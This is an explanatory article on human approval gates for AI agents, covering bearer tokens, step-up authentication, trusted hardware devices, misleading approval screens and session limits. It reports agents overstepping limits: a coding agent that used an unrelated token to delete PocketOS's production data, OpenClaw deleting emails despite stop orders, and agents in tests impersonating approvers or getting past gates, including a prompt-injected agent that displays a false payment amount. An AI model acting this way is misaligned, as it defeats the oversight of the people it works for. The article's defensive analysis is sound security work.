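# When an AI system should need a fresh physical confirmation from a person before it acts

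## How an agent's action comes to need a person's confirmation

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out actions through tools, whereas an ordinary chatbot only writes replies. A tool is an operation that other software offers, such as reading an email, transferring money or deleting a file. Companies use agents to deploy code, pay suppliers and sort through documents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) define agents by their capacity to decide and act "with limited human supervision". Agents are useful because they need little supervision, but this also means that a mistaken payment or deletion can go through before anyone has looked at it. Under one proposed safeguard, the agent must wait to take a consequential action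 until a person confirms it by a physical act, such as pressing a button on a separate device or giving a fingerprint.

### Why a morning's permission still works in the afternoon

Agents commonly reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting AI systems to outside services. The application that runs the agent first requests a list of the tools a server offers, then sends a call that names one tool and supplies its arguments (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). For a payment, the arguments would be the account and the amount.

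Before the service complies, it has to establish who is asking (authentication) and what that party may do (authorisation). A password authenticates an accounts clerk, but the clerk still needs authorisation to send half a million dollars. An agent usually gets both from a person, who logs in, reads a screen listing the permissions the agent wants, and agrees. A login server then issues an access token, a string of characters that represents that agreement. The Model Context Protocol specification requires the agent's software to attach the token to every request it sends over the web.

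These are typically bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) sets out how bearer tokens work in the OAuth standard for delegated access, and defines one as a token that any holder can use in the same ways as any other holder. If the token is valid, the service carries out the request. The person's original agreement fixes the token's scope (the kinds of action it covers) and its duration. The example token in the standard lasts 3,600 seconds, but it comes with a refresh token, which lets the software get a new access token without asking the person again.

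Suppose an employee connects an agent at nine in the morning and grants it administrator rights. At four in the afternoon, the agent calls a tool that deletes the production database, the live copy that customers depend on. By then the software has renewed the access token several times. The service checks that the token is genuine, unexpired, meant for this service and broad enough in scope. The token passes, so the service deletes the database. None of those checks establishes whether anyone wants this particular database deleted. *Step-up authentication for AI agents* (2026), a tutorial from WorkOS, which sells login software, describes this gap as real authorization without consent for the particular action.

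In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production data of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The company's founder had given the agent a routine task in a test environment. According to Notebookcheck, the agent ran into a credential mismatch, searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Someone had created that token for managing web domains, but it permitted any operation, and the agent used it to delete the data. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the side of Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, and describes the rule its interface had always followed as "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs" (a mutation is a request that changes data). Under that rule, Railway's software handled the agent's request as it would have handled one from a deployment script with the same token.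 The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Railway later recovered the data, and it now delays such deletions by 48 hours so that customers can undo them.

### Standing permission and the points where it stops

A standing permission is authority that a person grants once and that covers later actions without asking again. A token's scope is one form. Yan studied another, in which users choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. An "allow" rule grants standing permission, while an "ask" rule leaves each case for the person to decide. Without some standing permission, an agent would have to stop for approval each time it opened a file, which would make it nearly useless.

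An approval gate is a point where the system holds an action until someone approves or refuses it. A request that the system doesn't enforce is easy to mistake for a gate.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which of her emails to delete and to do nothing until she told it to. Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her account on his weblog. Her large inbox triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses its earlier conversation to free up working memory, and her instruction was lost. The agent kept deleting emails despite three typed orders to stop, and Yue had to run to the computer to halt it. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that it removed hundreds of messages. Yan concludes that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. Yue's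 order to ask first existed only as text in the agent's memory, and no separate software was in place to block deletions she hadn't approved.

A working gate therefore has to sit in the service that performs the action, or in a program that every call must pass through. Web security already has a roughly similar mechanism. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) specifies how a service can refuse a valid token because the login behind it was too weak or too long ago. The refusal includes the requirement to be met, such as a login within the last five seconds. The software sends the person back to log in, collects a new token and repeats the request. The paper's example is a shop that requires a stronger login for purchases above a certain value. The mechanism can work because a token may record when the person last logged in, and renewing the token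 does not change that time. A service that checked this record at four in the afternoon would find that the employee had last logged in at nine that morning.

A fresh login shows that the person was there a moment ago, but not that they agreed to the deletion. Step-up authorisation, as the term is used here, requires a stronger, fresh approval for a particular action within a session that is already under way. MCP's specification uses the name "Step-Up Authorization Flow" for a different process, in which an agent's software obtains a wider scope when its token does not cover an action. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) separates two questions that the shared name confuses, whether the software may take an action and whether the human is still present. If software met a requirement for the human's presence by obtaining a wider scope, it would gain more power without any more supervision. As of September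 2026, MCP had not adopted the Bertocci and Campbell standard, so a company that wants its service to require a recent human login through MCP has to build that part itself.

A physical confirmation is an approval that a person gives through a bodily act software cannot perform, such as pressing a button on a device or scanning a fingerprint. An agent that controls a computer may be able to click "Approve" on its screen, but it cannot touch a person's security key. The hardware must be a trusted device, meaning one outside the agent's control that registers the act and signs the approval. Such products are reaching the market. Burt (2026), in *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity*, reported in October that the company Token had introduced fingerprint authentication for AI agents.

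### A payment passes through the gate

A company might use an agent to handle purchasing. On an ordinary day, the agent has standing permission to perform hundreds of routine steps: it reads invoices, matches them to orders, updates the ledger and drafts replies to suppliers. It also has to pay one supplier 500,000 dollars, and the company wants its finance director to approve that payment.

In March 2026, IBM, the login company Auth0 and the hardware security key maker Yubico announced a design for cases of this kind, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Yubico, IBM & Auth0 add human checks to AI actions* (2026). Naveen Kaul of IBM Consulting described it in a post written jointly with Yubico. The design makes the sequence concrete, but it comes from the companies that sell the parts, and the post offers no results from actual use.

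1. The agent proposes an action. It has matched the invoice to an order and prepares a call to the payment tool with the supplier's account and the amount. In the vendors' design this is the work of IBM's watsonx agents. No money has moved.

2. A trigger fires. A trigger is the rule that decides which actions need a confirmation. Each proposed action passes through what Kaul calls a "policy-driven consent engine", which lets routine operations proceed and escalates the rest. Kaul's examples of what to escalate are transfers above a set threshold, dealings with new counterparties, access to highly sensitive documents, the release of code into critical systems, and security measures that could take a system offline. The payment trips the rule on its amount, and would trip another if the supplier were new.

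3. A request reaches the approver, the person whose confirmation the rule requires. Auth0's software sends it to the finance director directly, outside the agent's own conversation, and it reads "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X". The standard behind this step is Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, which lets a login server contact a person on a phone or another device. The agent need not sit idle meanwhile. As Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents* explains, it can continue with other tasks until the answer comes back.

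4. The approver acts on a device. The finance director reads the request and either rejects it or taps a YubiKey, a small hardware key made by Yubico. Kaul claims three things for the tap: it shows that the person is physically present, nobody can replay or remotely manipulate the authorisation, and it ties the approval to a verified identity.

5. The service checks the approval and executes. If no valid approval arrives, the payment should not happen, a property that engineers call fail-closed.

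Kaul says little about the last step, although it is important. WorkOS's tutorial describes it for deleting an environment, meaning one running set-up of a company's software, along with all of its data. Before deleting anything, the server looks for an approval record that belongs to the same user, names the same tool, has exactly the same arguments, has the status "approved" and has not expired. It then marks the record as used, so that a repeated call fails. In the payment example, the same checks would stop an approval for Vendor X from releasing money to Vendor Y. WorkOS considers the match on arguments the most important check and the one developers most often leave out. Without it, an agent could request approval for something harmless, wait for the click, and use the approval for a different action.

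Kaul does not state whether the key signs the amount and the payee or only proves that the finance director tapped it. If it only proves the tap, the link between the tap and the payment depends on the software in between. Tech Times' *YubiKey 5.8 Ships Hardware-Backed Authorization for AI Agent Workflows* describes later Yubico firmware that turns the key from a check at the start of a session into a means of approving single actions, although one of the standards it relies on is still in developer preview.

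### Whether a person, and whether a physical act

WorkOS's gate has all five steps and requires no special hardware. The user opens a link in a browser, logs in again with the account's usual method, reads what the agent wants to delete and clicks a button. Whether to use a gate and whether to require a physical act are therefore separate choices, and an argument for one is not necessarily an argument for the other.

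A company first has to decide whether an action needs a person's approval. A finance director, for example, may know something about a supplier that no rule contains, or may be the person who has to answer for the money. If a person is needed, the company still has to decide whether the approval must be physical and fresh. A click in a phone app might be enough, or a login from earlier in the day. A physical act is needed only if there is a real danger that software could give the approval in the person's place. A fresh approval is needed only if an earlier one could be out of date or be used for something the person never considered. Standards bodies have not settled how to do this for agents. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked the public how to bind an agent's identity to a human's for approvals of this kind, and NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*,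 still lists the work as soliciting comments.

Critics of the requirement have three main objections. People who receive many requests may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Waiting for a person slows the agent, and companies often buy agents for their speed. Other controls may protect better, including narrower permissions, actions that can be undone, and automated reviewers, which are models or classifiers that allow or block an agent's actions in place of a person.

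## What a physical confirmation proves, and which devices can provide it

*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) argues in detail that software could often give an approval in a person's place. "HITL" stands for "human in the loop", the usual name for a person who approves an agent's critical actions, and the "I" stands for "inalienable", meaning that the agent cannot take the approval away from that person. In tests on a cryptocurrency wallet service, a shopping site and a coding tool, agents built on many, but not all, current models got past the approval gates. The paper's central result extends beyond those tests to any gate with a certain layout.

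### How an agent can pass for the person

The setup has a person, a service that carries out actions, and a machine between them, such as the person's laptop. Everything the person types or reads goes through the laptop, and so does every message to the service. Breckenridge and colleagues assume the worst case, that the agent controls the entire laptop.

An approval protocol begins with enrolment, when the service obtains data for checking later approvals. For each action, the parties exchange messages until the service holds a proof of approval, which it checks against that data. To be secure, the protocol needs a property called approval-binding, which means that whatever the agent does, the service accepts a proof for an action only if the person saw a request for that action and approved it. A service that rejected every request would meet this condition, so a usable protocol must also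 be complete, meaning that the service accepts when everyone follows the rules and the person approves.

With only these three parties, no protocol can have both properties, because the agent can impersonate the person. Any complete protocol includes instructions for the person, such as "if you agree, type in the code you received". The agent writes a program that follows the same instructions and runs it on the laptop. When the service requests approval, the agent passes the request to the program, has it agree, and sends back its answer. The service receives the same messages that a willing person would have sent. Because the protocol is complete, the service accepts them, even though the real person does not know about the action.

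A password can distinguish a finance director from an imitation only until the director types it on the laptop, because the agent then has it too. The proof doesn't cover the time before that, because it assumes that nobody starts with secret knowledge, and the director may have memorised the password years ago. An emailed code fails for a similar reason if the agent can open the inbox.

The paper acknowledges that total control is a strong assumption. It defends it on the grounds that agents have already escaped the restricted environments meant to hold them, and that models can find and exploit unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. The gates in its own tests failed without the agent taking total control. For a company, how well the assumption fits depends largely on where the agent runs. If a purchasing agent runs on a remote server and can reach neither the finance director's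 laptop nor the director's email, a click on that laptop may be good enough. A personal assistant that controls its owner's browser and reads their email is much closer to the total control assumed in the proof.

### What a trusted device has to add

Breckenridge and colleagues next add a fourth party that the agent does not control. This is usually a device, though a bank branch that the person visits would also count. The result depends on how well each link between the device and the other parties resists the agent. An authentic link lets the agent read messages but not alter them or insert its own, while a confidential link lets it insert messages but not read the real ones. The agent can delay or drop messages on any link, so it can always stop an approval from arriving, but a fail-closed gate blocks the action when no approval arrives.

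With such a device, a protocol that is both complete and approval-binding exists if and only if two conditions hold:

1. Either the device can show the person something that the agent cannot read, or the person can send the device something that the agent cannot forge.
2. Either the service can send the device something that the agent cannot read, or the device can send the service something that the agent cannot forge.

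If the first condition fails, the agent impersonates the person again, this time to the device. If the second fails, the agent impersonates the device, and the service enrols a key the agent made.

When both hold, the paper gives working protocols. In the simplest, the device creates a private key for signing and a public key with which anyone can check its signatures, then sends the public key to the service over an authentic link. The person tells the device to approve a payment, and the device signs the payment's details. Another version works with only a screen that the agent cannot read. The device displays the payment next to a fresh random code, and a person who agrees types the code into the laptop. The device signs only if it receives the right code with the right payment. The agent cannot start this exchange by itself, because it does not have the code until the person types it.

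The mathematics assumes that signatures cannot be forged and random codes cannot be guessed, and leaves the exact probabilities to later work. It also assumes that the service is honest and carries out exactly what the person approved.

The hardware conditions concern the key, the input and the screen. The service needs evidence that the signing key was generated inside a genuine device. Some manufacturers provide this through attestation, in which the device signs a statement about its own key and the service checks that statement against the manufacturer's public key. Nobody should be able to copy the key off the device, since an agent with a copy could sign without the device.

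The input must be one that software cannot operate. An ordinary phone touchscreen doesn't qualify, because a phone's accessibility tools let one app tap and type in another. A fingerprint sensor does, because its reading goes to secure hardware and bypasses the operating system. The buttons on a hardware wallet, a small device that stores cryptocurrency keys, also qualify. The screen should be a trusted display, which is one where the agent cannot show a false request. In most designs the display matters as much as the button, because a button press conveys so little.

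### A button press carries one bit

A button press shows that someone agrees, but not what they agree to. If the person reads the request on one machine and presses the button on another, the request they read may not be the one they approve.

Suppose an AI agent controls a finance director's laptop and is handling a $500,000 invoice from Vendor X. A prompt injection (an instruction hidden in material the agent reads) has led it to prepare a payment of $5,000,000, but the laptop displays "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X". The director sees that this matches the invoice and taps a security key. The key signs what the laptop sent it, which is the $5,000,000 payment.

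The service then checks that the key is genuine, the signature is valid, and the amount in the approval equals the amount in the agent's call. All three checks pass. WorkOS's rule that the arguments must match exactly does not catch the error, because both records contain the same wrong amount. The laptop's screen showed a different amount from the signed message, but the service has no access to what the screen displayed.

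If the device has its own trusted display, it shows the 5,000,000 it is about to sign, and an attentive director refuses. A trusted keypad also works. The director types the payee and 500,000 into the device, the signature covers those details, and the service rejects a payment of any other amount. Many banks have issued card readers that work this way.

*FIDO2 With Two Displays* (Hackenjos, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) describes how malware such as ZeuS and SpyEye altered bank customers' transfers while still displaying the original details, so customers gave genuine confirmations for payments they had never seen. The paper separates session authentication, in which one login covers everything that follows, from transaction authentication, in which the person confirms each critical transaction. Transaction authentication offers little protection against malware if the customer reads the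 details on the infected machine.

Agents add a complication because they may write the description themselves. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, points out that in the approval dialogs of coding agents, the person approves a summary in the agent's words, so a compromised agent can describe something harmless while a different action runs. Weng calls the missing guarantee "Consent Integrity" and borrows the idea from an older principle for digital signatures, "What You See Is What You Sign". The proposal requires a channel to the person that the agent cannot interfere with, and the work on I-HITL specifies which hardware could supply one.

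### The devices compared

Breckenridge and colleagues rate common devices against these conditions, using two passing grades, weak and strong. A device earns the weak grade if it meets the conditions when its owner uses it as intended, and the strong grade if it meets them even when the owner tries to let the agent approve actions on its own. The table gives the ratings and the main reasons.

| Device | Display the agent cannot fake | Input software cannot operate | Evidence that the key is genuine | Owner cannot hand over the key or its use | Grade |
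|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman (USB token with screen and keypad) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Ledger hardware wallet with a purpose-built app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Bank card reader with keypad | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the bank that issued the card | No | Weak |
| Security key without a screen, such as a YubiKey | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Countersign phone app (the paper's prototype) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong; on iPhones, only if the operating system is intact |
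| World app (proof of personhood) | Yes, for registered actions | No | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Push-approval app, such as Duo Mobile | Yes | Yes, with a fingerprint or face check | No | Yes | Neither |
| Authenticator app with six-digit codes | No | No | No | No | Neither |
| Code sent by text message or email | No | No | No key | No key | Neither |

Emailed and texted codes rank lowest because they have none of the required features. An agent with access to the inbox can read the code, and the person types it into a machine that the agent may control. Authenticator apps are no better, since they never show the action being confirmed, and the service usually delivers their secret as a QR code on that machine's screen.

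The top-ranked devices have practical drawbacks. Banks and employers issue the Talisman to their own customers and staff, so people cannot choose on their own to use one with a new service. Anyone can buy a Ledger wallet, but none of the apps Ledger ships provides the necessary signature. The wallet earns the strong grade only with an app that the researchers wrote.

Push-approval apps send a notification to a phone, and the user accepts or refuses. Breckenridge and colleagues judge these apps more harshly than many companies would. Duo's app can display any action and demand a fingerprint, but it fails because the service has no proof that the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app and has to trust Duo's report of the result. Breckenridge and colleagues accept that a service willing to trust Duo on all of this could reach the strong grade on Android phones. A company that already relies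 on Duo for every login may well find that acceptable, although the only evidence it could show an outside auditor would be Duo's own assurance.

The World app, which issues a credential after an iris scan, illustrates a different mistake. It gives good evidence that a unique human is involved, but by default the person confirms by tapping the touchscreen, which software can imitate, and the proof does not cover the description on the screen. A draft specification would record whether a biometric check took place, which would raise the app to the strong grade for registered actions.

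### What YubiKey 5.8 adds

Yubico, IBM and Auth0 built their design for agent approvals around a security key, the YubiKey. A tap on a YubiKey is hard to fake, and the private key never leaves the device. But the device has no screen, so the person has to rely on the laptop to show what they are signing. Under the worst-case assumption, the agent therefore chooses the message that the tap approves.

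Yubico (2026) promises "verifiable, hardware-backed authorization" from its 5.8 firmware, released in July. Its product chief, Albert Biketi, says that organisations using agents must enable "dynamic verification of human intent". The relevant feature is a signing extension that lets a key sign any message exactly as a service or app composed it, whereas an ordinary login signature covers technical data about the login. For example, a key could sign "pay Vendor X 500,000 dollars", and the bank could check the signature against those words.

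Yubico's *5.8 Firmware Specifics* warns that the extension is still a preview and is likely to change before the final specifications are agreed. More important, firmware cannot add a screen. In the payment example, the new key would still sign "pay Vendor X 5,000,000 dollars" while the laptop displayed the smaller sum. The extension ties the signature more closely to the payment, but it does not make it any more certain that the director read the payment being signed. The Talisman has no signing extension and receives the action inside an ordinary login challenge, but it earns the strong grade because it displays that action before it signs.

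So Biketi's phrase claims too much, because a tap verifies only that someone touched the key. The tap is still useful. An agent that goes wrong at night cannot get a signature while the key is in a drawer, and during the day it must deceive a person each time it needs one. A company could also make up for the key's missing display by sending the request to a phone that the agent cannot reach, where the director would read it before tapping the key. The company would then depend on the phone, and on the service to make sure that the payment shown on the phone is the one the key signs.

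### Countersign and the phone as a trusted device

Breckenridge and colleagues built a prototype, Countersign, to show that ordinary phones can meet the conditions. It also runs on Ledger wallets. The service needs about 1,000 lines of code, and each app needs about 150. The team tested the system end to end on an Android phone, an iPhone and a Ledger Flex.

On Android, the phone's secure hardware generates a signing key at enrolment, along with a certificate, traceable to Google, which records that nobody can export the key and that each use requires a fingerprint or similar check. Google also confirms that the phone's operating system is unmodified and its copy of Countersign is genuine. When a request arrives, the app displays the exact text it will sign, blocks other apps from drawing over it, and waits for the approver to complete the fingerprint or similar check. The service asks Google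 for a new verdict on the phone with every approval.

If Countersign guarded the gates in the paper's tests, a hijacked agent could at most make a request appear on the owner's phone. That would be a large improvement, but the fingerprint sensor detects only that the right finger touched it, not what was on the screen. The app and the operating system link the touch to the request on the screen, so an attacker who took over the operating system could break that link. Google's verdict reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, because the phone measures its system software only when it starts up.

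iPhones offer less evidence. Apple provides no statement about whether the owner has removed the phone's built-in restrictions, and the fingerprint or face requirement is something the app promises and the hardware does not certify. The Ledger version avoids dependence on a phone altogether, at the price of a separate gadget. In every version the service has to change its own software, and an approver who loses the device must enrol a new one, because any backup of the key would be a copy.

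Phones carry a further risk as trusted devices because agents have started to run on them. Hackenjos and colleagues noted that many banks had replaced dedicated card readers, which customers disliked carrying, with phone apps that made the phone a single point of failure. They propose that the user check the details on two devices, so that an attacker has to compromise both. The finance director would read the amount on both the laptop and the phone, and approve only if the two amounts match.

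Android once had a sturdier solution called Protected Confirmation, which used a protected part of the phone, separate from the main operating system, to show the prompt and collect the answer. Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation* states that the approval holds with high confidence even if an attacker has compromised Android or its kernel, the core of the operating system. It adds that the phone's design had to prevent the kernel from interfering with the screen or faking the user's input. An app could attach extra data to the signed message, but Android Developers' *Android Protected Confirmation* warns that the user has confirmed only the text of the prompt. If the prompt mentioned 500 dollars and the attached data 5,000, the service had to treat only the 500 dollars as approved.

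Android's developers withdrew their support for the feature. In a note preserved in OmniROM's *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, they wrote that each manufacturer had to maintain its own costly code and that few app developers had adopted the feature. They conceded that the more popular alternatives are "less secure". However, OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"* records a change that removed deprecation marks as "inadvertent", and Android Developers' *ConfirmationPrompt*, a reference page updated in February 2026, still describes the feature without a warning. Breckenridge and colleagues treat it as deprecated and urge phone makers to bring back something equivalent. Hackenjos and colleagues found that the latest version of the main web standard for logins had also dropped support for confirming individual transactions. Trusted displays have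 been technically possible for years, but it has been hard to get anyone to pay for them.

### Whether people read the screen

A trusted display guarantees only that the request shown to the approver is the true one. Breckenridge and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether the approver understands the request or approves it without checking. The best evidence on that question comes from cryptocurrency, whose users have been approving transactions with personal keys for years and usually cannot reverse a mistake.

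In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) recruited people who had already used such wallets and gave each person six requests to sign or reject in a simulated wallet on a computer screen. Half the participants saw what wallets normally display, which is raw code or a list of technical fields. The others also saw a plain-English sentence about what the signature would do, highlighting on the important fields, and a coloured risk rating.

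Two of the six requests were dangerous. One gave a stranger unlimited permission to spend the user's tokens, and 36.5% of the people with the normal display signed it, compared with 9.8% of those with the explanations. The other was a phishing request, which 32.7% signed with the normal display and 17.7% signed with the explanations. Overall, the share of correct decisions rose from 67.9% to 84.2%. The share who signed a harmless login request also rose, from 61.5% to 86.3%, and the rise for a second harmless request was even larger, so the explanations did not simply frighten people into refusing.

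About a third of experienced users approved each of the dangerous requests on a normal wallet screen, and no protection for the key would have stopped them. The study was limited because participants had no real money at stake and saw the requests in a browser, not on the small screen of a hardware device. The risk ratings were close to instructions, so the plain language does not explain the whole effect, and a system might rate a new kind of attack wrongly. The paper also reports a sample of 128 people, but its percentages and main statistical test fit 103. The differences on the dangerous requests are large enough that the general conclusion probably holds, but the exact figures are less certain.

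The evidence on payments is more hopeful. In a preliminary survey of 50 people, Qin and Duan found that 78% said they checked the amount and 71% the recipient's address, while few looked at the technical fields. A payee and an amount are easy to read and fit on a very small screen. A software release is much harder to confirm because thousands of changed lines do not fit, and if the device displayed only a file name or a checksum, the approver would have to trust somebody else's description.

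In February 2025, attackers stole about 1.46 billion dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Bybit kept its reserves in a wallet that released money only after three authorised people had signed with hardware wallets. The attackers tampered with the web application in which the signers reviewed transactions. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, the application displayed a routine transfer while it sent the hardware wallets a different transaction that gave the attackers control of the reserves. The attackers obtained three valid signatures for it. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports that a later forensic investigation by the security firm Sygnia also found that someone had manipulated the transaction during signing.

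No AI agent was involved, but as in the payment example, the screen was untrusted and the physical act was genuine. Every signature came from an authorised person with the right device in hand. Requiring three signatures added little protection, because all three signers relied on the same web application.

The hardware wallets had their own screens. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last, said afterwards that he had not checked the transaction on his device, and *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, also reports that the signers approved without verifying the full details there. Checking might not have helped. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed what such devices display and found that the data was not human-readable, so a signer could easily mistake the false transaction for the true one. Bybit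 had also approved a transaction of a similar technical type some weeks before. The three analysts think signing without understanding is "highly likely to occur" and that designers should plan for it.

They also suggest that Bybit could have used a simpler wallet, restricted to the few kinds of transfer it needed, because a device can describe a simple transfer in words. Likewise, a company that wants meaningful approvals of an agent's actions should request them only for actions that a device can describe in a line or two, and the service, not the agent, should write that description. The company should also request few approvals, because people become less attentive as requests accumulate.

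### Approvers who hand their approval to the agent

So far we have assumed that the approver is honest and at worst inattentive. But an approver who has to touch a device forty times a day has good reason to look for a way to let the agent do it. Breckenridge and colleagues also mention that a person might let the agent act, profit from the result, and blame the agent if it goes badly.

The weak and strong grades differ in whether the owner can let an agent give approvals in the owner's place. With a bank card reader, an owner can leave the card in a reader connected to the laptop and tell the agent the PIN, and the bank then cannot distinguish the agent's approvals from the owner's. Many cryptocurrency wallets let the owner write down a recovery phrase from which anyone can rebuild the key, and the owner can give that phrase to an agent. With a strong device, the owner cannot extract the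 key, add a second device that the agent controls, or switch off the requirement for a fingerprint at each use.

Whether a company needs the strong grade depends on whose interests the gate protects. If it protects the approver, as when a person limits what an assistant may spend from their own account, the weak grade is enough, because an approver who defeats the gate mostly harms themselves. If it protects others, such as the company's shareholders or a bank's other customers, the strong grade is needed, because the service cannot assume the approver will cooperate.

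Neither grade prevents an approver from giving the device to a colleague. Only a biometric check at every approval would do that. A Ledger wallet accepts a press from anyone who can unlock it, so it protects against this less well than a phone that requires the finance director's own fingerprint.

A strong device also creates accountability. Each approval leaves a signature that outsiders can verify, and the device's owner cannot plausibly claim that the agent approved the action alone. Breckenridge and colleagues think these signatures could be useful in regulation, because laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight without specifying how to prove it took place. They add that a signature is not evidence of "due attention".

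The paper gives that qualification too little weight. The people who signed at Bybit would look fully accountable by this measure, since each of them physically approved the transaction on a personal device. If the device shows something unreadable, the signature records consent to something the signer could not have understood, and a company could use that signature to shift blame from a badly designed system to an employee. The accountability argument is fair to the approver only when the display is trustworthy and clear.

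All of this assumes that an agent cannot touch things, as Breckenridge and colleagues state openly. They acknowledge that a determined owner could attach sensors and a motor to a device so that the agent could press its button, but they see having to do so as a considerable obstacle. An owner who built such a mechanism also could not easily claim to have known nothing about it.

The argument is convincing for a motor that the approver installs, but less so for a robot that is in the building for other reasons. An agent that could direct a warehouse or household robot might use it to press the button on a security key that someone had left plugged in, without the key owner's help. The signature would then prove only that something had pressed the button. Fingerprint sensors would stay secure for longer than buttons because they require a particular person's finger rather than just pressure.

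## How long an authorisation should stay valid

A signature from a trusted device shows that the right person approved an action, but the approval may be old. A finance director might approve a $500,000 payment to Vendor X on Monday, and the purchasing agent might not send it until Friday. By then the supplier may have corrected the invoice, or a colleague may have paid it by another route. To renew the approval, the company asks the director to confirm that they still agree, knowing what has happened since, even though the Monday approval has not formally expired.

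Each renewal interrupts someone, so a company has to choose where to require one. It also has to be clear about what it is renewing, because a login, a proof of presence and an approval can each become outdated, and renewing one does not renew the others.

### A recent login, a recent touch and a recent approval

A recent login is the weakest evidence, because it may not involve a person at all. Many companies use single sign-on, in which employees log in once with an identity provider that then confirms their identity to other services. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), NIST's rules for logging in to US government systems, points out that a session with one service can expire while the session with the identity provider is still open. The provider can then confirm the employee's identity again without asking them to do anything. Unless the service checks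 when the employee last logged in with the provider, it may treat someone who is away from their desk as having just logged in.

Proof of presence requires the person to do something now. Temoshok and colleagues define a property called authentication intent, which requires the person to respond explicitly to each request, for example by pushing a button on the device. It is meant to make it harder for malware to use a connected key without the owner's knowledge. A phone that recognises its owner's face does not necessarily meet this condition, because the camera may capture the face while the owner is doing something else, so the owner must also tap a button.

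An approval for a single action also records what the person agreed to, because the signature covers the payment's details. The approval still ages, though, so one given on Monday for the right payment is four days old on Friday.

### How old a login may be

A service that uses the OAuth step-up protocol (RFC 9470) to refuse a valid token can state two requirements. `acr_values` lists the kinds of login the service will accept, and `max_age` sets how many seconds may have passed since the last active authentication. RFC 9470 counts an authentication as active only if the user responded to a prompt, which excludes the silent renewals that single sign-on permits. If the person cannot log in strongly enough, the login server should return an error. Otherwise the agent's software could keep obtaining tokens that the service rejects.

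Requiring a recent login does not limit how many actions follow it. If a shop requires a login from the last five seconds, software with permission to make purchases could make several in that time on the same login. Bertocci and Campbell let each service decide when to require a recent login, and they warn that very short-lived tokens cause frequent prompts if software uses them for routine work. They suggest that the software keep both an ordinary token and a short-lived one. An agent could then read invoices with the ordinary token and use the short-lived one only for a payment.

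A service can also require a new login at regular intervals, whatever the person or agent is doing. NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels*, a chapter of the same guidelines, sets an overall limit, which ends a session after a fixed time, and an inactivity limit, which ends it when the person has done nothing for a while. Both limits depend on how much confidence the service needs in the person's identity.

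| Level | Confidence in the login | Overall limit | Inactivity limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic | 30 days (recommended) | Optional |
| 2 | High, with two proofs of identity | 24 hours (recommended) | 1 hour (recommended) |
| 3 | Very high, with a key that nobody can copy off the device | 12 hours (required) | 15 minutes (recommended) |

Every service must set some overall limit, but the guidelines set a binding maximum only at the highest level, where it is 12 hours. After being inactive for too long, a person at level 2 may resume with just a password or a fingerprint, while a person at level 3 must repeat the full login. The guidelines apply to government systems, and private companies can adopt them voluntarily.

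Shorter limits are not always safer. Temoshok and colleagues warn that if people have to keep presenting their credentials, they look for workarounds, such as having software store the PIN that unlocks a key. The login records then show a recent confirmation even though nobody was present.

### An agent that works through the night

NIST's limits exist to confirm that a person has not walked away without logging out, but people who use agents often want to walk away. For example, an employee may start an agent at six in the evening, ask it to match a month of invoices to orders, and go home.

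If the service counts the agent's requests as activity, the 15-minute inactivity limit never takes effect, even though the employee is asleep. If it counts only what the employee does, the session ends at a quarter past six and the agent stops. The 12-hour limit ends the session at six in the morning, whether the agent is opening a file or paying a supplier. None of these outcomes depends much on how risky the agent's actions are.

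The guidelines cover access tokens separately. A service must not treat a token alone as evidence that the person is present, and Temoshok and colleagues note that a token may remain valid long after the person has left. The warning is correct, but a company can still apply every limit in the table to its employees' logins while its agents keep working for weeks on renewed tokens.

Time is also a poor measure of how much an agent can do. In a 12-hour session, an employee who makes ten payments an hour can make 120, while an agent that sends one every ten seconds can make 4,320. Cutting the agent's session to six hours would still allow 2,160, so a cap on the number of payments or their total value would protect the company better than a shorter session.

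A company can let the agent's permission for routine work last through the night and require a separate approval for each large payment, regardless of the session's age. The payment then either waits until morning or is approved by the director before leaving work. An approval given in advance must stay valid for hours, which makes it more important that nobody can use it twice and that the service detects if anything changes.

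### Making an approval work only once

In a replay attack, someone records a genuine approval and sends it again later. Passwords don't protect against this, because the same password works every time. To prevent it, the service usually issues a new random number, called a challenge, for each approval, and the device includes that number in what it signs. If someone records an approval on Monday and resends it on Friday, the service rejects it because it contains Monday's number.

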